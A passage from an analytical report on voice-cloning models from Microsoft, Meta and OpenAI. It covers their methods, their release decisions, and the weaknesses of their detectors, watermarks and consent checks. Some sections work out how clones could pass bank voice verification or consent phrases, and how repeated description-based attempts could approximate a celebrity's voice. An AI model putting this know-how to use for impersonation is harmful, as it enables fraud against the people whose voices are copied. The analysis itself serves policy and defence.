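### What Microsoft said about release

In a short passage on misuse in the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use VALL-E to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular speaker. They suggest that a detection model could recognise VALL-E's output and promise to apply Microsoft's AI principles in further development.

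In the VALL-E 2 paper, Chen and colleagues go further, calling the system "purely a research project" and saying that Microsoft currently has no plans to put it into a product or expand public access. They name the same two risks. They write that if the model were to serve unseen speakers in the real world, it should come with a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves the use of their voice, and with a model that detects synthetic speech. The statement also appears on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* website, with a link for reporting abuse.

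These conditions are sensible, but Microsoft did not say how it would meet them. It has not described how the protocol would confirm that the person giving consent is the person in the recording, and it has not published a detector for VALL-E 2 or an error rate for one. The researchers worked "under the assumption" that the target speaker agrees, which does not verify consent.

Microsoft also published no tests of the dangers it named. Testing the threat to voice identification would mean playing cloned speech to a voice-identification system and counting how often it accepts the clone. The researchers already used a speaker-verification model to measure similarity, but they report only average scores, which don't give an acceptance rate. An attacker could improve the odds of being accepted by generating several clips and using the best one. Keeping the best of five raised VALL-E 2's average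 similarity on LibriSpeech from 0.643 to 0.687.

Microsoft reported no test of whether an impersonator using the clone could fool the speaker's relatives or colleagues, especially over a phone line. It also didn't explain how it weighed these risks against the benefits it mentions, such as giving a voice to people with aphasia or ALS, or say what evidence would change its decision. In an article for Microsoft Research Asia, also titled *VALL-E 2*, Liu lists the company's six general principles for responsible AI but reports no test of this system.

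### "Too dangerous to release"

The press reported this statement much more dramatically. Live Science's headline, *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*, continued "but it's too dangerous to release, scientists say". Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just made an AI voice generator so convincing it's too dangerous* said the researchers considered a public release irresponsible and dangerous. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it* raised the possibility that the whole thing was a "clever marketing ruse".

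Microsoft says that it has no plans to release the model and, a few sentences later, that the model "may carry potential risks". It doesn't give the risks as the reason, though readers could reasonably infer a connection, since the same paragraph calls for safeguards before real-world use. Microsoft also doesn't use the words "dangerous" or "irresponsible". Its wording, "currently, we have no plans", leaves it free to release the model later, while "too dangerous to release" implies that somebody assessed the danger and found it unacceptable.

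Microsoft also uses the same sentence to describe its plans for VALL-E R, a related model that it promotes for its speed and reliability. This suggests that the sentence is a standard notice for research demonstrations more than a judgment that VALL-E 2 is unusually convincing.

### Copies, a restricted product and a false release

Microsoft kept the models private, but the method was public. By 11 January 2023, a programmer known as enhuiz had opened a public repository for an unofficial version of VALL-E. It had about 2,900 stars on GitHub by October 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, though stars show interest in a project rather than how many people have a working copy. According to the instructions in git.ecker.tech's *VALL-E*, a copy of the project, the example is unusable and a trained model is "yet to come".

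SourceForge's *VALL-E 1.0 Release notes* (2023) report that another independent version, released in April 2023, reproduced the paper's results. It included training commands, a demonstration and support for Mandarin. The notes give no listening tests or similarity scores, so they don't show how closely this version matched Microsoft's model.

Microsoft's papers suggest that a capable group could build a close copy of VALL-E. Wang and colleagues trained it on 16 graphics processors, using public recordings and an existing codec. Chen and colleagues later found that 10,000 hours of speech gave nearly the same results on LibriSpeech as 50,000, though similarity on the more varied VCTK voices kept improving with more data. Withholding a trained model makes a copy slower and more expensive to produce, but publishing the method limits how long this protection lasts.

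Microsoft sells voice cloning in a restricted form through personal voice, a feature of its Azure speech service. Only customers Microsoft has approved can use it, and the speaker must record a statement of consent. These requirements are close to the protocol recommended in the VALL-E papers. Microsoft has also published other speech models, including VibeVoice, which it released with open weights. None of these is a release of VALL-E 2.

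In March 2026 the aggregator gentic.news reported, in an article labelled as AI-generated, that Microsoft had put VALL-E 2's code and trained weights on GitHub, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (*Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2*, 2026). The article's details don't match the research. It lists naturalness scores of 4.2 for VALL-E 2 and 4.3 for real speech, on a scale that Chen and colleagues didn't use for naturalness, and it describes a stage of "semantic tokens" that VALL-E 2 doesn't have. On 31 July 2026, Microsoft still stated on its VALL-E 2 page that it had no plans to put the model into a product or expand public access.

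## Meta's Voicebox

Five months after Microsoft described VALL-E, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that clones voices without predicting audio tokens one after another. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained it to fill gaps in recordings, which also enabled it to clone voices. Meta published the paper and some audio samples but withheld the model and code, and unlike Microsoft, it gave the risk of misuse as the reason.

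### Filling a gap by flow matching

Le and colleagues trained Voicebox by hiding a continuous stretch of each recording and having the model restore it from the full transcript and whatever sound remained. Voicebox represents sound as a mel spectrogram with 100 frames per second and 80 numbers per frame, each describing the energy in one band of frequencies. A separate network, the vocoder, turns the finished spectrogram into audio.

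A person can say the same words in many ways, so there is no single right way to fill in the missing stretch of audio. A model that predicts the audio directly tends towards the average of all the plausible versions. Suppose the missing audio were one number, equally likely to be 5 or −5. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, which never occurs in the data.

Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise and moving it gradually to one plausible answer. Leaving out a tiny constant, each training step works as follows:

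1. Take a real spectrogram $x_1$ and draw random noise $x_0$ of the same size.
2. Pick a random time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$.
3. Give the model the mixture, the time, the visible sound $x_{\text{ctx}}$ and the phonemes $z$, lined up with the frames.
4. Train the model to predict the velocity, meaning the direction and speed that lead from the noise to the recording. On this straight path it is always $x_1 - x_0$.

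The training lowers the squared error on the hidden frames, which the mask $m$ picks out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, m \odot \big[(x_1 - x_0) - v(x_t, t, x_{\text{ctx}}, z)\big] \big\rVert^2.$$

To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a small step $h$ in the predicted direction:

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v(x_t, t, x_{\text{ctx}}, z).$$

In the one-number example, the model at first predicts a velocity towards the middle because both answers are equally likely. As $t$ grows, a positive number becomes better evidence for 5, so the velocity there turns towards 5. If the noise is symmetric around zero, positive starting values end at 5 and negative ones at −5, so the result is always a value from the data.

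Le and colleagues compared the two approaches on small models trained on 1,000 hours of speech. Flow matching reached a speaker similarity of 0.597 and direct prediction 0.520, with almost the same number of misheard words. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists images, video, proteins and robotics among the method's other uses.

### Why a gap-filler can clone a voice

Voicebox clones a voice by treating the voice sample and the new text as one recording, with the audio for the new text missing. A small duration model predicts the length of each new phoneme from how long the speaker holds the phonemes in the sample. The main model then fills in the missing audio frames. As with VALL-E's continuations, the most plausible way to fill them is with the same voice in the same room.

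Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) says a two-second sample is enough, and the training set-up suggests why. Le and colleagues hid the whole recording in 30% of training examples and between 70% and 100% of it in the rest. The average for the rest was 85%, which leaves 2.4 seconds of a 16-second clip, the maximum length, so a two-second sample is an ordinary training case. Similarity rose quickly with longer samples and then levelled off, and Voicebox needed about two thirds as much audio as VALL-E to reach the same score.

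A setting called guidance strengthens the copy. At each step, the software computes one velocity with the text and visible sound ($v_{\text{ctx}}$) and one without them ($v_{\varnothing}$), then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{v} = (1+\alpha)\,v_{\text{ctx}} - \alpha\,v_{\varnothing}.$$

In *Audiobox*, Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of guidance on Voicebox's successor. Similarity on audiobook voices was 0.734 with guidance ($\alpha = 0.7$) and 0.671 without it.

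Because Voicebox can use sound on both sides of a gap, it can also replace a few words in the middle of a genuine recording. In one test, Le and colleagues covered half of each recording with loud noise, and a speech recogniser got 41.2% of the words wrong. After Voicebox regenerated the covered parts from the transcript, the error rate was 2.0%. If the transcript is altered, the same process puts new words into a real person's sentence.

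Le and colleagues trained the English model on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a second model on 50,000 hours in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese. They also trained smaller models on parts of the English set to see how much the amount of data mattered.

| Training data | Speaker similarity | Words misheard |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 0.151 | 2.3% |
| 600 hours | 0.417 | 2.1% |
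| 6,000 hours | 0.573 | 2.1% |
| 60,000 hours | 0.645 | 2.1% |

With 60 hours of training data, the model already speaks clearly, but its voice similarity score is about what two unrelated people would get. Nearly all the benefit of more data was in cloning. The smaller datasets also had proportionally fewer speakers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more hours from that of more voices.

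The multilingual model can imitate a person's voice in a language they may not know, though less faithfully than when the voice sample and text are in the same language. For German text, similarity to the sampled voice was 0.632 with a German sample and 0.435 with an English one. Across English, French and Portuguese text, the model averaged 0.481, compared with 0.335 for the older system YourTTS.

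### The comparison with VALL-E

Le and colleagues tested the English model with three-second samples from the same kind of LibriSpeech recordings that Microsoft had used. In the first test, the sample came from a different recording of the same speaker, and in the second it was the opening of the recording that the model had to continue.

| Measure | VALL-E | Voicebox |
|---|---|---|
| Words misheard, separate sample | 5.9% | 1.9% |
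| Speaker similarity, separate sample | 0.580 | 0.681 |
| Words misheard, continuation | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Speaker similarity, continuation | 0.508 | 0.616 |

Both of Voicebox's error rates are slightly below the 2.2% for real recordings. The similarity scores compare each output with a sample that has passed through the system's own decoder, so they don't reflect any damage the decoder does to the voice. In the continuation test, comparing outputs with the original audio instead increased Voicebox's lead in similarity from 0.108 to 0.141.

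Listeners rated Voicebox 3.71 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 3.19 for YourTTS and 4.01 for real recordings. The test did not include VALL-E because Microsoft had not released it. Meta then decided not to release Voicebox either, so outside researchers could not include it in their own tests.

Meta said Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E, but its speed depends on how many times the software evaluates the velocity. With two evaluations and no guidance, Voicebox took about 0.31 seconds to generate ten seconds of speech, compared with 6.2 seconds for Meta's reimplementation of VALL-E. With 64 evaluations, Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E. Meta's tests used 32 evaluations by default, and guidance doubles the work of each, so Voicebox takes about as long as VALL-E at that setting. The best speed and the best similarity in Meta's announcement therefore come from different settings.

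Eight evaluations offer a useful compromise between speed and similarity. In a test with smaller models, eight evaluations gave a similarity of 0.481, compared with 0.508 for 32. Based on interpolation between the published timings, eight evaluations would take roughly 0.9 seconds without guidance, which is still much faster than VALL-E.

### Publishing the method and keeping the model

Meta wrote that it was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". It said sharing research was important but that it also had to strike "the right balance between openness with responsibility". It published the paper, the samples and a description of a classifier for detecting Voicebox's speech.

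Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox was unusual for the company. The Stack contrasted it with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with the release of Meta's LLaMA language models that February under a non-commercial research licence. Meta also published the weights and code of AudioCraft, a family of models that generate music and sound effects. Since the company was willing to release other audio generators, it plausibly withheld Voicebox because the model could copy a person's voice.

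The Independent noted that Meta named no specific harms. The paper refers to the risks of a model that can speak "in the style of arbitrary people", but Meta, like Microsoft, published no test of those risks and didn't say what would change its decision.

As with VALL-E, withholding the model was less effective because Meta had published the method. The paper gives the layer sizes, learning rates, masking proportions and number of training steps, and the main model has only 330 million parameters. Kim and colleagues, who tried to make a model forget ten speakers, later trained their own version of Voicebox from scratch.

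### A classifier for Voicebox's speech

Meta's classifier detected whether speech was synthetic, whereas GPT-4o's output classifier checks who is speaking. Le and colleagues built Meta's classifier as a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a spectrogram. It had six blocks, each scanning first along time and then along frequency, and a final layer that reduced the result to one score. To classify a recording, the software moved a window along it in 250-millisecond steps and averaged the scores.

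The team trained the classifier on about 100 hours of real audiobook speech, along with versions in which Voicebox had regenerated 30%, 50% or 90% of the phonemes. They tested it on separate LibriSpeech recordings in two tasks. The first was to distinguish Voicebox's output from original recordings. The second was to distinguish it from real recordings that the team had converted to spectrograms and back with Voicebox's vocoder, HiFi-GAN, so that both classes had passed through the same last step.

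| Share regenerated | Accuracy against originals | Accuracy against vocoded real speech | Vocoded real speech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 27% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 21% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of real and synthetic clips. Random guessing would score 50% on either task.

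Meta's announcement calls the classifier "highly effective", which fits its perfect scores. But Le and colleagues found that it could just as easily tell original recordings from real speech that had only been passed through the vocoder, HiFi-GAN, most likely by recognising traces the vocoder leaves. The 100% scores may therefore measure how well the classifier detects HiFi-GAN, and it would label a genuine recording processed with HiFi-GAN as fake.

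This is why the classifier's success on Voicebox may not carry over to other generators. VALL-E, for example, generates audio with EnCodec's decoder, which wouldn't necessarily leave the same traces. Even Meta's next model would have lacked the cue, because Vyas and colleagues replaced HiFi-GAN, which handled music and other sounds poorly, with EnCodec. The results on vocoded speech suggest that Voicebox leaves some traces of its own, but a model with different training could leave different ones. Le and colleagues didn't test the classifier on any other generator or on telephone audio. Because Meta didn't release Voicebox, any cloned voice the public heard would have come from another generator.

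The detector is also weak on small edits. Le and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 30% to the averaging, because most windows then contain no regenerated speech. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while altering far less than 30% of it. An editor could also paste only the new word into the original file, so that the rest never passes through the vocoder. Le and colleagues did not test that case. Judging a recording by its most suspicious windows would work better for such edits but would also raise more false alarms.

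### Audiobox and the terms of access

Le and colleagues had planned to look into fingerprints that make generated speech easier to detect. Meta's next model, Audiobox, came with a watermark. Meta announced the model on 30 November 2023 and opened a public demonstration on 11 December.

Audiobox kept Voicebox's gap-filling and flow matching but was trained on music, sound effects and 160,000 hours of speech, including podcasts and conversations. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, average similarity across five collections of recordings rose from 0.531 for Voicebox to 0.642 for the speech version of Audiobox. The largest gain, from 0.452 to 0.608, was on telephone conversations, where Voicebox, trained on audiobooks, had been weak.

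Voicebox copied everything about a sample, including its mood. Audiobox can take the voice from a recording and the delivery from a written description. When Vyas and colleagues asked for an emotion or style different from the sample's, the output's similarity to the speaker was 0.377, close to the 0.395 for real recordings of one person in different styles. This would help an impersonator, who could use the voice from a calm interview to fake a distressed phone call.

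Meta tested the watermark against 11 kinds of alteration, such as added noise, echo and changes of speed. The detector missed at most 0.3% of marked clips and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unmarked ones. The tests did not include passing the audio through a neural codec, which erased the AudioSeal watermark in Kyutai's tests on Moshi.

Anyone outside Illinois and Texas could use Meta's Audiobox demonstration for non-commercial purposes. VentureBeat attributed the exclusion to state laws on collecting voice recordings. Its reporter found the clone of his own voice "eerily similar", if not exact. To add a voice, a user had to read out a prompt that changed at short intervals. According to Meta's *Audiobox* (2023), this made it very hard to use somebody else's recording, but Meta gives no failure rate for the check.

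Meta released the model itself only to researchers it selected, under a research-only licence. Meta's *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024) offered ten grants of up to $50,000 each, with access to the code and trained weights. Applicants had to belong to a non-profit, academic or research institution and propose work on audio generation or on problems such as detecting impersonation. Institutions in Illinois and Texas were again ineligible. SUTD's *Audiobox Responsible Generation Grant* (2024) reports that Soujanya Poria's team in Singapore received a grant.

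This approach fell between Meta's handling of Voicebox and an open release, and it let outsiders study the model's risks directly. It also relied more on the licence than on technology, because a researcher with the code and weights could probably switch off the watermark.

Meta had taken the demonstration offline by February 2026, and it has not released Voicebox. It runs its newer audio products as services. Engadget's *Meta's new AI transcription model can distinguish between multiple speakers and languages* (2026) covers Muse Voice Transcribe, which transcribes speech but doesn't generate it. In November 2026 Meta added spoken conversation to its Muse assistant in the United States. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* that users can choose from hundreds of voices.

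## OpenAI's Voice Engine, from private preview to restricted product

OpenAI put its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, into products but restricted what customers could do with it, whereas Microsoft and Meta kept their cloning models from the public. Voice Engine had been generating speech for ChatGPT users for six months when OpenAI announced, on 29 March 2024, that it could also copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. Only a few partners could use it to clone voices. OpenAI now sells voice cloning to selected customers, using newer models.

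### A cloning model behind the preset voices

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) is the fullest public account of the system. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to learn which sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. Given new text and a 15-second voice sample, the model turns random noise into speech by diffusion, a method closely related to the flow matching in Meta's Voicebox. OpenAI gives no equations, but a standard diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a noisy recording, whereas Voicebox learns a velocity.

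Voice Engine copies a voice from an audio sample, without fine-tuning for each speaker. Willison (2024) had assumed that OpenAI fine-tuned the model, and compared the actual method to prompt engineering because the sample alone determines the voice. The sample also determines the accent and mood. A French speaker's sample produces English with a French accent, and Jeff Harris of OpenAI told TechCrunch that an excited sample makes all the resulting speech excited. The version he described had no controls for tone or pitch, whereas Meta's Audiobox could change a voice's delivery.

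OpenAI calls the model small but hasn't published its size, similarity scores or listening test results. Harris would say only that the training data was a mix of licensed and publicly available recordings.

The preset voices work the same way as the clones. For the text-to-speech service that OpenAI opened to developers in November 2023, professional actors recorded 15-second samples, one for each of six voices. In both cases the model generates speech $y$ from $p(y \mid w, v)$, where $w$ is the text and $v$ is the voice sample. Ordinary developers could supply any text, but $v$ had to be one of OpenAI's six recordings. The model was thus already in commercial use, and OpenAI restricted only the choice of voice sample. It could open or close access to cloning without retraining the model. This control depended on keeping the model on its own servers, because anyone with a copy of the weights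 could have supplied any sample.

| Date | Step | Source of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI develops Voice Engine | Public and private samples, for internal tests |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT's voice mode | Actors chosen by OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Text-to-speech for developers | Six actors' samples |
| Late 2023 | Private tests of cloning | Speakers chosen by partners |
| 29 March 2024 | Public announcement of the preview | The same, with about ten developers |
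| 15 December 2025 | Custom voices on newer models | Speakers chosen by eligible customers |
| 16 October 2026 | Prompt-to-voice | A written description, from any developer |

### What the partners used it for

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) illustrates the benefits of Voice Engine with examples from five partners, including Age of Learning, an education company that generated voice-overs and spoken replies to pupils. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, gave them spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered people who cannot speak a choice of natural voices that stay the same across languages.

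The fifth partner was the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the US health system Lifespan. One of its young patients had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour. Her doctors, Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos, used Voice Engine to recreate her voice from the audio of a video she had recorded for a school project. A system that needed an hour of studio recordings could not have helped her, because she could no longer make them.

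Only some of these uses depend on cloning a particular person's voice. Livox's users and Dimagi's health workers need a suitable voice, which a larger set of presets might also provide. Age of Learning used the voices of actors it had already cast, according to TechCrunch. HeyGen's translations and the patient's restored speech each need one person's voice, and the patient's would be the hardest to replace. OpenAI did not publish the number of patients in the programme or any measure of how closely the restored voices matched the originals.

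The feature that helped this patient also helps an impersonator, who can find 15 seconds of many people's speech in videos online.

### An election year and the Biden robocall

OpenAI wrote that the risks of imitating people's voices were "especially top of mind in an election year". That January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters had already received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November.

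The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes how the political consultant Steve Kramer organised the calls. He emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January. The acquaintance used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. The next evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls, which displayed a phone number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

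The $150 mostly paid for somebody's time. The part of the script in Biden's voice is about 620 characters long. TechCrunch saw documents that priced Voice Engine at $15 per million characters, and at that rate generating that part would have cost about one cent.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using false caller ID, although it had confirmed in February that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). Kramer was also acquitted of state criminal charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

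The robocall was a concrete example of the election misuse that worried OpenAI, but it also showed that holding back Voice Engine could only partly prevent such misuse, because Kramer's acquaintance had used a commercial rival and needed little more than an hour.

### Banks that accept a voice as identification

Some banks use speaker verification to identify customers from a short piece of speech, as KQED explains. Customers typically say a set phrase, which may stop someone who has only an old recording, but a text-to-speech clone can say any phrase. TechCrunch notes that the journalist Joseph Cox had already used a clone to get past one bank's system.

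Such systems are vulnerable because their designers built them to distinguish between people, and a clone's voice is much closer to the customer's than another person's is. As a rough illustration, suppose that similarity scores average 0.78 for two recordings of one person and 0.64 for a clone and its target, as in the VALL-E 2 tests, and 0.17 for unrelated people, and that all three kinds of score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

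| Threshold | Real customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.71 | 24% | almost none | 24% |

The lower threshold stops almost all strangers but hardly any clones. The higher one stops most clones but turns away a quarter of the bank's customers. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can call three times still has about a 56% chance of getting in. Real systems may do better, because a bank can add a detector for synthetic speech.

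US senators had questioned large banks about cloned voices before OpenAI's announcement, ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. OpenAI then recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. Sam Altman made the same argument at a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, where he said it terrified him that some institutions accept a voiceprint, and that "AI has fully defeated that", according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). He warned of a "significant impending fraud crisis". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* quotes his prediction that "some bad actor is going to release it".

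"Fully" is stronger than the evidence here supports, because a successful attack on one bank doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. His advice doesn't depend on that word, because a check that a cheap, widely sold tool can sometimes pass is poor protection on its own for a large transfer.

At least one large supplier has left the voice biometrics business. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reported that Amazon would end its caller identification service on 20 May 2026. A consultant quoted in the article attributed the decision to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, so the closure is weak evidence that the industry took OpenAI's advice.

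Removing voice login also does not protect people who are fooled by a cloned voice. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. No voiceprint system was involved in that decision, and none is known to have played a part in the Italian bank Fideuram's loss of €95 million, which *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) attributes to AI impersonation. Goldstein and Sattar say voice fraud in banking grew by roughly 30% in 2025, and they recommend combining voice analysis with checks on behaviour and transactions. Both work for a company that sells fraud detection, and they acknowledge that many banks still regard cloned voices as an emerging threat.

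### Safeguards for about ten developers

OpenAI had planned a larger preview. Earlier in March, it had told journalists that up to 100 developers could join through an application process (The Japan Times, 2024). OpenAI cut the number to about ten after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists.

Those partners had to accept several rules:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right.
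- They needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent.
- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

TechCrunch adds that partners had to agree not to clone minors, political figures or people who had died. OpenAI also monitored use and put an inaudible watermark in the audio. Harris said the company could use the watermark to identify its own recordings and the developer responsible. He called it "tamper resistant" but did not promise that it was impossible to remove, and OpenAI did not share the detector.

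Most of these safeguards are contract terms, which can work when a company knows all of its partners and can monitor them, but are much weaker with thousands of customers. OpenAI therefore set two conditions for any broad deployment of synthetic voice technology. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should have a "no-go voice list" that detects and blocks the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent figures.

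The two conditions guard against different failures. A consent check protects everyone, not just public figures, but can fail if someone fakes the consent. A no-go list works without anyone's cooperation but protects only the people on it. Either one could have stopped the recording in the Biden case.

### A warning that was also an advertisement

OpenAI announced Voice Engine but would not sell it. Other companies already sold voice cloning, so OpenAI's decision did little to reduce the supply of cloned voices. Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups offered the technology, some of them to the public. TechCrunch listed five, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and wrote that the technology was not novel. ElevenLabs had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion that January, according to Entrepreneur.

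The announcement brought publicity, and Biometric Update wrote that the tool was so good that people would almost certainly misuse it after a wide release. OpenAI had published polished samples but no test against its competitors, so readers had to take the quality largely on trust. Associated Press' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine* reported that the company had applied for a trademark on the name just over a week before the announcement. The price in the documents TechCrunch saw worked out at less than $1 per hour of speech, far below ElevenLabs' rate, which suggests that a commercial launch had been close.

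Still, there is a reasonable case for the announcement. Nover wrote in *That robot sounds just like you* that it felt "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot". Nover argued that cloned voices were more dangerous than other AI media because they lacked telltale flaws, such as the extra fingers in generated images, and that other developers might be less careful than OpenAI. On this view, banks and the public needed to hear about the capability before it became common, no matter who sold it first. A demonstration from the maker of ChatGPT would get more attention than one from a start-up.

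OpenAI's conduct fits both accounts. It had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, well before there was public attention to gain, and it gave up a planned release to 100 developers. But in 2023 it already knew what its model could do, and it could have urged banks to drop voice login without naming a product. Altman's complaint in 2025 suggests that the warning had less effect, at least on banks, than OpenAI hoped.

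### Custom voices

In March 2025 OpenAI released new audio models. Developers could use only its preset voices for the time being, but OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways for them to bring their own. The Decoder wrote that the GPT-4o family had apparently replaced Voice Engine.

OpenAI listed voice cloning as a product nine months later. Its *Changelog* dates support for custom voices "for eligible customers" to 15 December 2025. A week later, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) referred to "broader access", so some customers probably had it already. Salama wrote that the product was limited to keep its use safe, and suggested it for customer support agents and brand characters. OpenAI does not publish its eligibility criteria, and customers have to ask its sales team.

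An approved customer uploads two recordings, as OpenAI explains in its current guide:

1. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed phrase in one of 16 languages. The English version has the speaker claim to be "the owner of this voice" and agree that OpenAI may make a synthetic model of it. Any departure from the wording causes a failure.
2. The sample recording contains the voice to copy and may last at most 60 seconds. For use with GPT-Live, it must last at least ten seconds and include at least five seconds of actual speech.

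The voices in the two recordings must match, or the service rejects the speaker. Each organisation can create up to 20 voices this way.

The phrase makes impersonation harder because hardly anyone has said that sentence by chance, so an impersonator can't assemble the consent recording from interviews and social media posts. But the check relies on recognising a voice, a method Altman called defeated when banks use it. Someone could clone the target's voice with another company's tool, generate the phrase and pair it with a matching sample. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tests the consent recording for synthetic speech. In 2024 Harris had described a test in which users would read randomly generated text to prove they were present. Random text would stop someone from reusing an old consent recording, though a cloned voice could read it too. The selection of customers may therefore protect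 people more than the phrase does, since an approved company could lose its account and contract.

The phrase also covers less than "informed consent" might suggest. The speaker agrees to let OpenAI make a model of their voice but does not name the customer, the purpose or an end date. A customer can use one consent recording to create several voices from the same speaker. A separate contract could settle these matters, and professional actors will usually have one.

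The check would also exclude the patient whose case OpenAI used to show what cloning could do. She had lost fluent speech, so she probably couldn't read the phrase exactly, and a voice altered by illness might not match the one in her school video. OpenAI's guide describes no exception for people like her. A relative or doctor could confirm consent, but that would need a different procedure.

Custom voices also make it harder to keep a conversational model in its assigned voice. OpenAI could build a check for GPT-4o around a handful of actors' voices. When customers add their own voices, an output check has to use each customer's sample as its reference, and that sample lasts a minute at most.

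### Voices from a written description

Since 16 October 2026, any developer who uses OpenAI's service has been able to create a voice from a written description instead of a recording, a feature OpenAI calls prompt-to-voice. The developer describes an adult voice in up to 2,000 characters, covering qualities such as accent, pitch, roughness and pace. The voices work only with GPT-Live. They are free to create, and each organisation can keep up to 100.

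The voices have no original speaker, so there is nobody to ask for consent. OpenAI forbids requests for children's voices and for imitations of a named person, public figure or fictional character. It also warns that voices aren't guaranteed to be unique.

A developer could still describe a famous voice without naming its owner. A description contains much less information about a voice than a recording does, so one attempt would rarely come close. With many attempts the odds improve. In the voice analysis of Sky, about 2% of the actresses were at least as close to it as Scarlett Johansson. If 2% of the voices from a good description were that close to a chosen target, the chance of getting at least one among 100 would be

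$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

The 2% figure comes from a different comparison. A resemblance of that kind would probably not fool a bank or a close relative, but it might be enough for an advertisement that exploits a celebrity's voice.

### The 2024 conditions and the current products

| Measure | Preview, March 2024 | Voices from recordings, 2026 | Voices from descriptions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
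| Access | About ten developers | Eligible customers | All developers |
| Speaker's consent | Required by contract | Spoken phrase and voice match | No speaker |
| No-go list | Promised as a condition of wide release | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Telling listeners | Required | Not covered in the guide | Required |
| Watermark | On all audio | Not covered in the guide | Developers must keep any that is present |

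OpenAI has largely met the condition on consent, with the weaknesses described above. The service itself now checks the spoken phrase, whereas the preview relied on its partners' promises.

There is no public evidence of a no-go list. OpenAI's guide names several reasons for rejecting an upload, including malformed audio and a mismatched speaker, but not resemblance to a prominent figure. The *Changelog*, Salama's post and OpenAI's technical reference, *Create voice*, don't mention such a list either. The rule against asking for a named person's voice makes the developer responsible, whereas the 2024 condition called for a system that detects and blocks the voice. OpenAI may have such a system without describing it, perhaps to avoid helping people get round it. Secrecy isn't necessary, though, since ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* publicly explains a policy of restricting clones that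 approximate the voices of prominent public figures.

OpenAI could also argue that the condition doesn't yet apply to voices from recordings, because it set the condition for broad deployment and still chooses which customers can create those voices. That argument is harder to make for prompt-to-voice, which is open to every developer. During the preview, OpenAI barred partners from letting individual users create voices. According to its current guide, OpenAI expects some applications to create voices for their own customers and counts those voices towards the limit of 100.

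## Published models with the cloning part removed or withdrawn

A developer that publishes open weights (model parameters that anyone can download and run) can't restrict the choice of voice the way OpenAI did with Voice Engine, unless it leaves out whatever the model needs to copy a new voice. Microsoft and Kyutai both tried to leave this out in 2025, though Microsoft had first published a model that could clone anyone's voice.

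### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model for podcasts and other long conversations. The user supplies a script and a voice sample for each speaker, and the model generates up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four voices.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VibeVoice Technical Report*, explain how the samples enter the model. An encoder compresses each one to 7.5 frames per second, and each frame is a vector of continuous numbers instead of a set of codebook tokens. The software then joins the samples and the script into one sequence,

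$$X = [\,\text{Speaker}_1{:}\,z_1,\dots,\text{Speaker}_N{:}\,z_N,\;\text{Speaker}_1{:}\,T_1,\dots,\text{Speaker}_N{:}\,T_N\,],$$

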